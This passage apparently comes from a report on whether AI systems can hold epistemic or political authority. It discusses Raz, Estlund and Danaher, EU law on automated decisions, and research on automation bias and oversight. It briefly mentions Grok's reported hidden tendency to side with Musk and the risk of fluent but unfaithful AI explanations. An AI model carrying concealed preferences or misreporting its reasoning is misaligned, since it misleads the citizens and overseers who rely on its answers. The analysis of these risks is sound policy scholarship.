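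A patient with a rare disease might reply that she wants the right diagnosis, whether or not the system that makes it understands it. Lange roughly agrees. Because some AI systems already do the job of epistemic authorities, Lange would rather reject theories that require an authority to have beliefs than conclude that these systems don't qualify.

The disagreement is partly about the word "expert", but it matters in practice when circumstances change. Suppose the AI predicts from past records that home visits will save ten lives a year. If the visits work because nurses notice dangerous combinations of medicines, an analyst who knows this can tell that the benefit will shrink if pharmacies start making the same check. A system that has learned only the statistical pattern might still predict ten. Current language models may not be limited in this way, since they can discuss causes as well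 as correlations, and *Experts or Authorities?* predates the proofs of 2026.

Understanding is also useful after somebody has found an answer. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in OpenAI's 372 papers, they could use them in many new ways, some of practical value. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well.

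On the hybrid view, the council should decide the budget by listening to an analyst who uses the AI's forecast and can defend it under questioning. That is sensible advice about the factual part, but the analyst has no more standing than the AI to tell residents whether saving lives or saving years of life matters more.

### Raz's test of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how superior judgment could justify obedience as well as belief. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he proposed that one person normally has authority over another if following the first person's directives would help the other act better on reasons that already apply to them than trying to work out those reasons alone.

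Raz compared authority to arbitration. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect a decision based on the merits of their cases. They are then supposed to act on that decision and stop arguing about the merits, since otherwise the arbitration would be pointless. On this view, an authority serves the people it directs, and its directives replace their own assessment of the underlying reasons.

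An AI could pass this test on the factual part of the budget. The councillors already have a reason to prevent deaths, and if they prevent more by using the AI's forecast than by using their own, the forecast should bind them. On Raz's account, however, authority varies from person to person. A paramedic who has driven the village roads for 20 years might do better to trust her own estimate of ambulance times, in which case the AI would have no authority over her on that point.

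An AI's claim to authority is harder to establish on questions of value. Raz believed that people can be wrong about what they have reason to do, so his theory allows that an AI could weigh lives against years of life better than a council does. But someone would have to show that it did, and there is no track record to appeal to, because no later event could show that the council had given years 30% too much weight.

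There may also be no correct answer for the AI to find. Raz thought that some options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other, nor are they equally good. If ambulances and home visits are incommensurable, even perfect judgment would not determine which to choose. People might still need somebody to pick, and Raz accepted that an authority can be valuable because it gives everyone a common answer, but the council can already provide one.

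Raz later limited his test to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. Most people would rather choose their own spouse than accept a better match from an expert. Residents could reasonably want to set their city's priorities themselves too, especially since people on the losing side have to go on living with those who won.

### Estlund: "what makes you boss?"

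The political philosopher David Estlund thinks it is a mistake to infer authority from knowledge. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls this the expert/boss fallacy and imagines replying to a would-be ruler who really does know best: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, a friend who is always right about your diet does not thereby gain the authority to decide what you eat.

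Estlund grants that some people know more about politics than others. But he argues that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view among them, and that reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. If someone proposes giving educated citizens extra votes, for example, others can reasonably suspect that educated people share a bias that does more harm than their knowledge does good, even if nobody can say what the bias is.

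Citizens have at least as much reason to have that suspicion about AI. Tests have found political slants in popular models, and a company can change a model's instructions without telling anyone. On Estlund's view, the system has no claim to rule a resident who would have preferred ambulances if she could reasonably refuse to be ruled by it, even if she cannot prove that it undervalues years of life.

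The argument's weak point is the word "reasonable", because some sensible people also reject majority rule. Estlund answers that majority rule has less to justify because it doesn't require judging any citizen wiser than the rest. He also requires democracy to make better decisions than chance would, so accuracy still matters. A council that rejected a well-tested forecast because it disliked the result would weaken its own claim to obedience.

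In the budget dispute, Estlund's argument allows the council to adopt the AI's forecast, and perhaps obliges the council to consider it, but the decision's authority would still come from the council's vote. If the AI became so good that no reasonable person could doubt its forecasts, residents could no longer reasonably dispute that home visits save ten lives, but they could still ask who had decided to judge the options by lives saved.

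Raz and Estlund disagree most sharply about an AI that is demonstrably better at judging questions of value too. Raz's main test would favour obeying it, unless the question was one that people should settle for themselves. Estlund would still ask for a justification that reasonable people could accept. Estlund's position seems stronger for collective decisions, because calling an AI "demonstrably" better assumes a shared standard of success, and people usually vote because they lack such a standard.

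### Danaher and reasons that citizens cannot follow

John Danaher applied Estlund's argument to computers in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). By "algocracy" he meant a system in which algorithms structure public decisions and limit people's ability to take part in or understand them. He worried that such a system could be too complicated for people to follow even if its workings were fully public, and he set aside the more familiar worry that governments hide what data they collect.

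The Riemann proof is an extreme example of openness without understanding. Anyone can download the code. According to a Chinese news report, 科学网's *“AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), a written version exceeds 250,000 pages and is too long to publish. Two leading mathematicians, Terence Tao and James Maynard, reportedly expect people to need time to absorb the proof. Mathematicians can accept this because they have an independent way of knowing that the theorem is true.

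A resident who loses her ambulance has no such check on the council's priorities. She can test the decision only by examining the reasons for it and saying which ones she rejects. If the AI has combined thousands of considerations in a way nobody can follow, publishing every one of them would not help her much.

Democracy has never required citizens to understand everything. Few people can follow a central bank's economic model or the statistics behind a drug approval, but some can, and a parliamentary committee can question them. AI would differ seriously from these cases if no human could follow its reasoning, or if the only people who could worked for its supplier.

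Danaher considered two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the benefits, including lives that better forecasts might save. Or they could adapt, using human reviewers or technology that helps people keep up with the algorithms. He doubted that either response would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. Language models can now explain a forecast in ordinary language and answer questions about it, which makes adaptation look more promising than it did when he wrote. But the explanation would have to be faithful to how the system reached its answer. A fluent but unfaithful explanation would leave the resident worse off than a refusal to explain.

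His worry applies differently to the two parts of the budget. The council could tolerate an opaque forecast of lives saved if it kept comparing past forecasts with what happened. It could not justify an opaque ranking of lives against years in the same way, because residents can check a ranking only by understanding the reasons for it. *Facing AI*, a short abstract on trust in AI, warns that deference can harm democratic deliberation as well as people's own expertise. In the city, this could happen even if nobody gave the AI a formal role. Residents might stop attending budget meetings because they can't follow the forecasts, and then nobody would discuss whose lives to put first, a question residents are as well placed to answer as anyone.

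## What could limit misplaced deference?

Remedies for misplaced deference work best when they help someone notice a particular error and give that person the power to correct it. Requiring an official to approve every decision does neither by itself. Most remedies also have a drawback, because people who become more sceptical of an AI tend to reject some of its good advice too.

The main remedies target different steps on the path from a reputation for objectivity to political authority:

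| Step | Remedies that could interrupt it |
|---|---|
| People distrust human decision-makers | Prosecuting corruption, opening decisions to scrutiny |
| They believe the AI has no side | Independent audits, published instructions, change logs |
| They defer out of habit | Deciding before seeing advice, showing uncertainty, consulting several models |
| Institutions build on the AI's answers | Legal limits on automated decisions, staff who can decide unaided |
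| Disagreeing becomes harder | Reasons, appeals, rival statistics |

The first step is easy to overlook, but ordinary reforms can help with it. Albania's reforms apparently did so before its AI minister was given any work.

### When does a score become a decision?

A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what it knew about her. It told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the lending decisions.

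In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even when a bank then decides whether to lend. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU relied on that finding.

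Otherwise, OQ could have been left without an explanation from either company. SCHUFA would not have had to give one because the bank made the decision, and the bank could not have explained how SCHUFA calculated the score. Residents of South could have a similar problem with the council and its supplier.

The ruling makes it harder for an institution to avoid the law by adding a human signature, because the test is how far the person who signs relies on the score. By that standard, Kentucky's risk scores probably are not an automated decision-maker, but the Polish job-centre software looks like one, because clerks almost never changed its result.

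This test depends on evidence that an applicant may not have. The score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU did not say how often a lender must follow a score for it to play a "determining role", and a rejected borrower cannot inspect a bank's other files. The ruling also lets people contest a refusal, though they may still not get the loan.

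Article 22 could change. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that a European Commission proposal would turn it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal.

Even in its present form, the article protects people only from decisions about them as individuals. A resident who faces a longer ambulance journey because the council built in North would probably have no claim under it, since nobody scored her. She would have to rely on ordinary politics and administrative law.

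### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many that affect access to jobs, credit and public benefits. The European Commission's current text of *Article 14* requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

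Most of this is not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. In December 2025 the Spanish AI agency AESIA (2025) had noted that the standard covering human oversight was still under development.

| Provision | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
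| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance by older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

"Older" systems are those already on the market when the rules start to apply. If a supplier has sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling that model as long as the design does not change significantly. So a welfare agency could apparently buy such a system in 2028 and have until August 2030 to meet the requirements.

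Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system has the right to ask whoever used it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU did not postpone this right, and according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the EU did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

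The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Article 86 does not itself give people a right to have the decision reconsidered, so that right would have to come from another law.

The AI Act's duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias is an unusual attempt to write psychology into law. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does too little about design and working conditions, which also cause over-reliance. An inspector can confirm that a manual mentions automation bias but will struggle to tell whether a clerk is aware of it while working. Even a clerk who is aware of it may have no time to check the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI.

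The July changes also softened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Reasons and a second look

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri recommends three principles for making an AI system's authority acceptable to the people subject to it:

- **Integration:** institutions that people already recognise as entitled to make rules, such as legislatures and public agencies, should write the rules for important AI systems.
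- **Familiarity:** people should be able to find those rules in plain language, see when they change and learn why.
- **Contestation:** anyone affected should be able to get an impartial reconsideration within a published time limit, with a remedy if the decision was wrong.

For the hospital system, the council would vote on how to weigh distance against medical need, publish the weights, and explain any later change. A company could not settle these matters in a private instruction to its model. Abiri accepts that explaining every output may be impossible, and suggests publishing the system's general principles and sending short letters explaining decisions with serious consequences.

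How an appeals process works matters as much as whether one exists. Abiri wants reviewers to have guaranteed access to the records they need, and doesn't want an authority's silence to count as a refusal. A public register would list appeals, their outcomes and any rule changes that followed. It might have shortened Robodebt, because most claimants never heard about the tribunal's 2017 ruling against income averaging.

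Appeals correct few errors if few people use them. Suppose a benefits system wrongly rejects 1,000 people, 50 of them appeal, and 40 win. Although 80% of the appeals succeed, 960 people still don't have the money they are owed. The agency must therefore use successful appeals to find similar cases, which costs more than correcting one file.

Reasons also help only if people can check them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people in total solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made it much easier to check the AI's answer than to solve the maze alone. A letter telling a benefit claimant which payslip the system used would make a decision easier to check in this way, unlike a fluent page about "overall need".

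Abiri's proposal aims for people to recognise authority as rightful, but procedures can bring that recognition without improving decisions. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China in which describing a policy as lawful raised its perceived legitimacy, even when the policy was online censorship and the description included no guarantee of rights or independent courts. Abiri warns of "legitimacy-washing" for this reason. An appeals office that never changes a decision could increase misplaced deference by making people think somebody had checked.

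### Deciding before seeing the advice

Officials who see an AI's answer first may never form a view of their own. One remedy is to make them record a provisional decision before the system shows them anything.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. Together, the designs significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong advice, compared with simply showing them the advice and an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a company that competes on user satisfaction has a reason to leave them out.

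A study of professionals found a more serious drawback. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. The extra step did not make them slower.

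When an AI is usually right, indiscriminate scepticism leads people to reject more good recommendations than bad ones. If a system gives 90 good recommendations and 10 bad ones, and a new procedure makes officials reject an extra tenth of each, they will lose nine good recommendations and avoid one bad one. That may still be worthwhile if the bad recommendation would send an innocent person to prison, but is less likely to be if the system is forecasting next month's hospital admissions.

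### Showing uncertainty

An AI that expresses doubt could help people decide when to be sceptical. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions along with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed uncertainty in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

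The hospital system could report that it expects 60 emergencies a day in North but that anything from 45 to 75 is plausible. If the range for South is 40 to 70, residents can see that the forecast barely separates the districts. Officials may worry that admitting this will reduce public trust, but the loss is probably small. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 participants, including one on the BBC News website, and found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly.

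However, the range has to reflect the model's actual uncertainty. A model can be confidently wrong, and a supplier could make it sound modest without making its confidence match its accuracy. The council would also still have to decide how much weight to give distance, which no margin of error can settle.

### Asking several models

If residents get different recommendations from three models on where to build a hospital, they can see that AI has not settled the question. Comparing answers is one of the easiest remedies, since anyone can put the same question to rival chatbots.

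In three experiments for *Does More Advice Help?*, Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin (2024) found that always showing a second opinion alongside an AI's advice reduced over-reliance on the AI but made people reject more of its correct advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. When participants could choose when to ask another person, over-reliance sometimes fell without an increase in rejected correct advice.

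Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

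Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so several models can learn the same mistake. They may also hire similar people to rate answers, aim for the same benchmarks, or train one model on the output of another. If hospital records everywhere understate the needs of people who have gone without care, switching to another company's model will not fix the problem.

A calculation shows how much it matters whether models' errors are independent. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 10% of the time. We can compare a case where their errors are independent with one where a shared flaw makes all three wrong on 5% of questions and their remaining errors are independent.

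| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three models agree | 73% of questions | 86% of questions |
| Chance that an agreed answer is wrong | 0.1% | 5.8% |

When the models share errors, they agree more often, and their agreement is about 40 times more likely to be wrong. The council should therefore treat disagreement as a good reason to investigate, but not treat agreement as proof. An adviser who uses different evidence, such as a paramedic who knows the roads, may help more than a fourth model would.

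### Audits, instructions and change logs

A public audit can make companies fix specific faults. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' facial-analysis systems often misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini retested the systems for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), along with two that the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
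|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved greatly, while the two it had not named still had high error rates. The three might have improved anyway, but the contrast suggests that publicity helped. However, the auditors had a correct answer for every photograph, which auditors of political advice often lack.

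A law requiring companies to publish audits can fail if they decide for themselves whether it covers them. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of the 391 employers it checked. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law gives employers so much discretion that outsiders cannot tell.

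Publishing a system's instructions is cheaper than an audit and makes some kinds of manipulation riskier. But published instructions may not reveal all of a model's preferences, as Grok's tendency to side with Musk showed.

With a change log, testers would know when to look for a hidden preference. They would still need to compare answers from before and after the change. If the supplier also had to keep old versions available to auditors, the earlier answers could be collected even after the change. The supplier would need some storage and computing for this, and might expose trade secrets to auditors, but the public would not need to understand how the model works.

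### Keeping people who can decide without the system

Human review offers little protection if the reviewers lose the skills they need. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

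This was not a randomised experiment, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. If dependence on AI did cause the fall, skilled professionals lost some of their ability within months. A planner who checks an AI's budget forecast a few times a year might lose skill without anyone noticing, because no later test reveals what the planner missed.

The council could have its planners handle a random 5% of routine forecasts without the AI system. The planners would stay in practice, and the council could measure how much the system improves on their work. However, some forecasts made without the system would be worse. In medicine, worse judgments could harm patients, so hospitals might prefer to train doctors on old cases with known results.

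### When citizens produce their own numbers

People can also challenge an official figure by producing a better one. In 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, began taking its drinking water from a local river, and residents complained about the water. Officials reported in 2015 that lead levels were acceptable. Their key figure, the level that the worst tenth of sampled homes exceeded, was 11 parts per billion, below the federal action level of 15. They had left out two samples with high readings that would have pushed the figure above 15.

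Residents worked with researchers at Virginia Tech to collect water from about 270 homes, and their figure was 27. A local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, then showed that more children had raised blood lead levels. The city switched back to its previous water supply in October 2015. The residents won by measuring the water again, which did more than a general complaint that the officials were biased could have.

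Rival statistics need money, expertise and legal protection. Argentina's government published implausibly low inflation figures from 2007 and later fined economists who published their own estimates. Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at MIT, collected online supermarket prices and estimated that inflation averaged about 20% a year between 2007 and 2011, while the official rate was about 8%.

AI could make this kind of challenge much cheaper. Residents of South who could not afford a consultant could ask a language model to help them reanalyse the council's ambulance records, if the council published them. Rival numbers can also prolong a dispute, as the two agencies' calculations did on the Kings River, but that dispute at least showed that the agencies were measuring benefits differently.

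### Does human oversight add control?

An official's signature can make an AI decision more acceptable without improving it. Starke and Lünich's participants preferred politicians working with AI to AI alone, but they had no way of knowing whether the politicians would change anything. If the politicians behaved like the Polish clerks, the public would be reassured by human involvement that included almost no human judgment.

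Technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies call for, and argued that the policies can therefore lend legitimacy to faulty systems. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complains, "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

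Experts can fail as overseers even when they are paying attention. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The table shows the share of mammograms they assessed correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
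| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group of radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists deferred much more than the people judging teachers in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study. This may be partly because they had no colleague's written evaluation to compare with the suggestion.

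An institution can estimate how much control its overseers have by checking what share of a system's errors they catch. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants and officials reverse 10 refusals. Even if every reversal is correct, the officials catch only 20% of the wrongful refusals. To measure the actual share, a manager could secretly insert cases with known mistakes and count how many the officials correct. Airports test their luggage screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to scans.

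If overseers catch few of the planted errors, the institution should give them more time and better evidence, or stop describing their approval as a safeguard. Green suggests that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, and submit that justification to democratic review. People would then make the main judgment while they can still reject the system, though individual mistakes would still need to be corrected later.

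### The cost of discrediting AI

Persuading people that an AI is biased may be the quickest way to weaken its authority, but it also weakens the AI's ability to correct false beliefs. The partisan warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive when it was arguing for conclusions that most economists accept.

Partisan warnings could also substantially weaken AI's ability to correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Their paper, *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, reports that belief fell by about 20% on average and that the effect lasted for at least two months. If a partisan warning reduced this effect by 28%, as the stronger warning did for economic beliefs, belief would fall by about 14% instead. Nobody knows whether the same proportion would apply, but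 people who spread conspiracy theories have a reason to try such warnings.

Distrust of AI can also return power to people who make worse decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) uses New York City records to compare judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. It estimates that following the algorithm could have cut crime by released defendants by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. These estimates come from simulations, and judges may have had aims that the algorithm ignored. Still, a campaign that removed all algorithms from the courts could keep thousands of people in jail unnecessarily.

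A city that used the predictions would still have to choose between reducing crime, jailing fewer people, and doing some of each.

Critics can avoid much of the harm by being specific. If they say "This system has overestimated admissions in North for three years," the council has a reason to adjust that one forecast, whereas "AI is biased" gives it a reason to ignore every forecast, including the accurate ones. Child-abuse hotline workers were similarly selective when they overrode many miscalculated scores but continued to use the tool.

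Specific criticism of an AI's answers takes more work than circulating a photograph of a chief executive with an unpopular politician, and it may be less effective politically. Parties that dislike the answers have little reason to mention what the AI gets right. Residents could judge the AI better if someone independent of both the supplier and the council kept a public record of its errors and successes.
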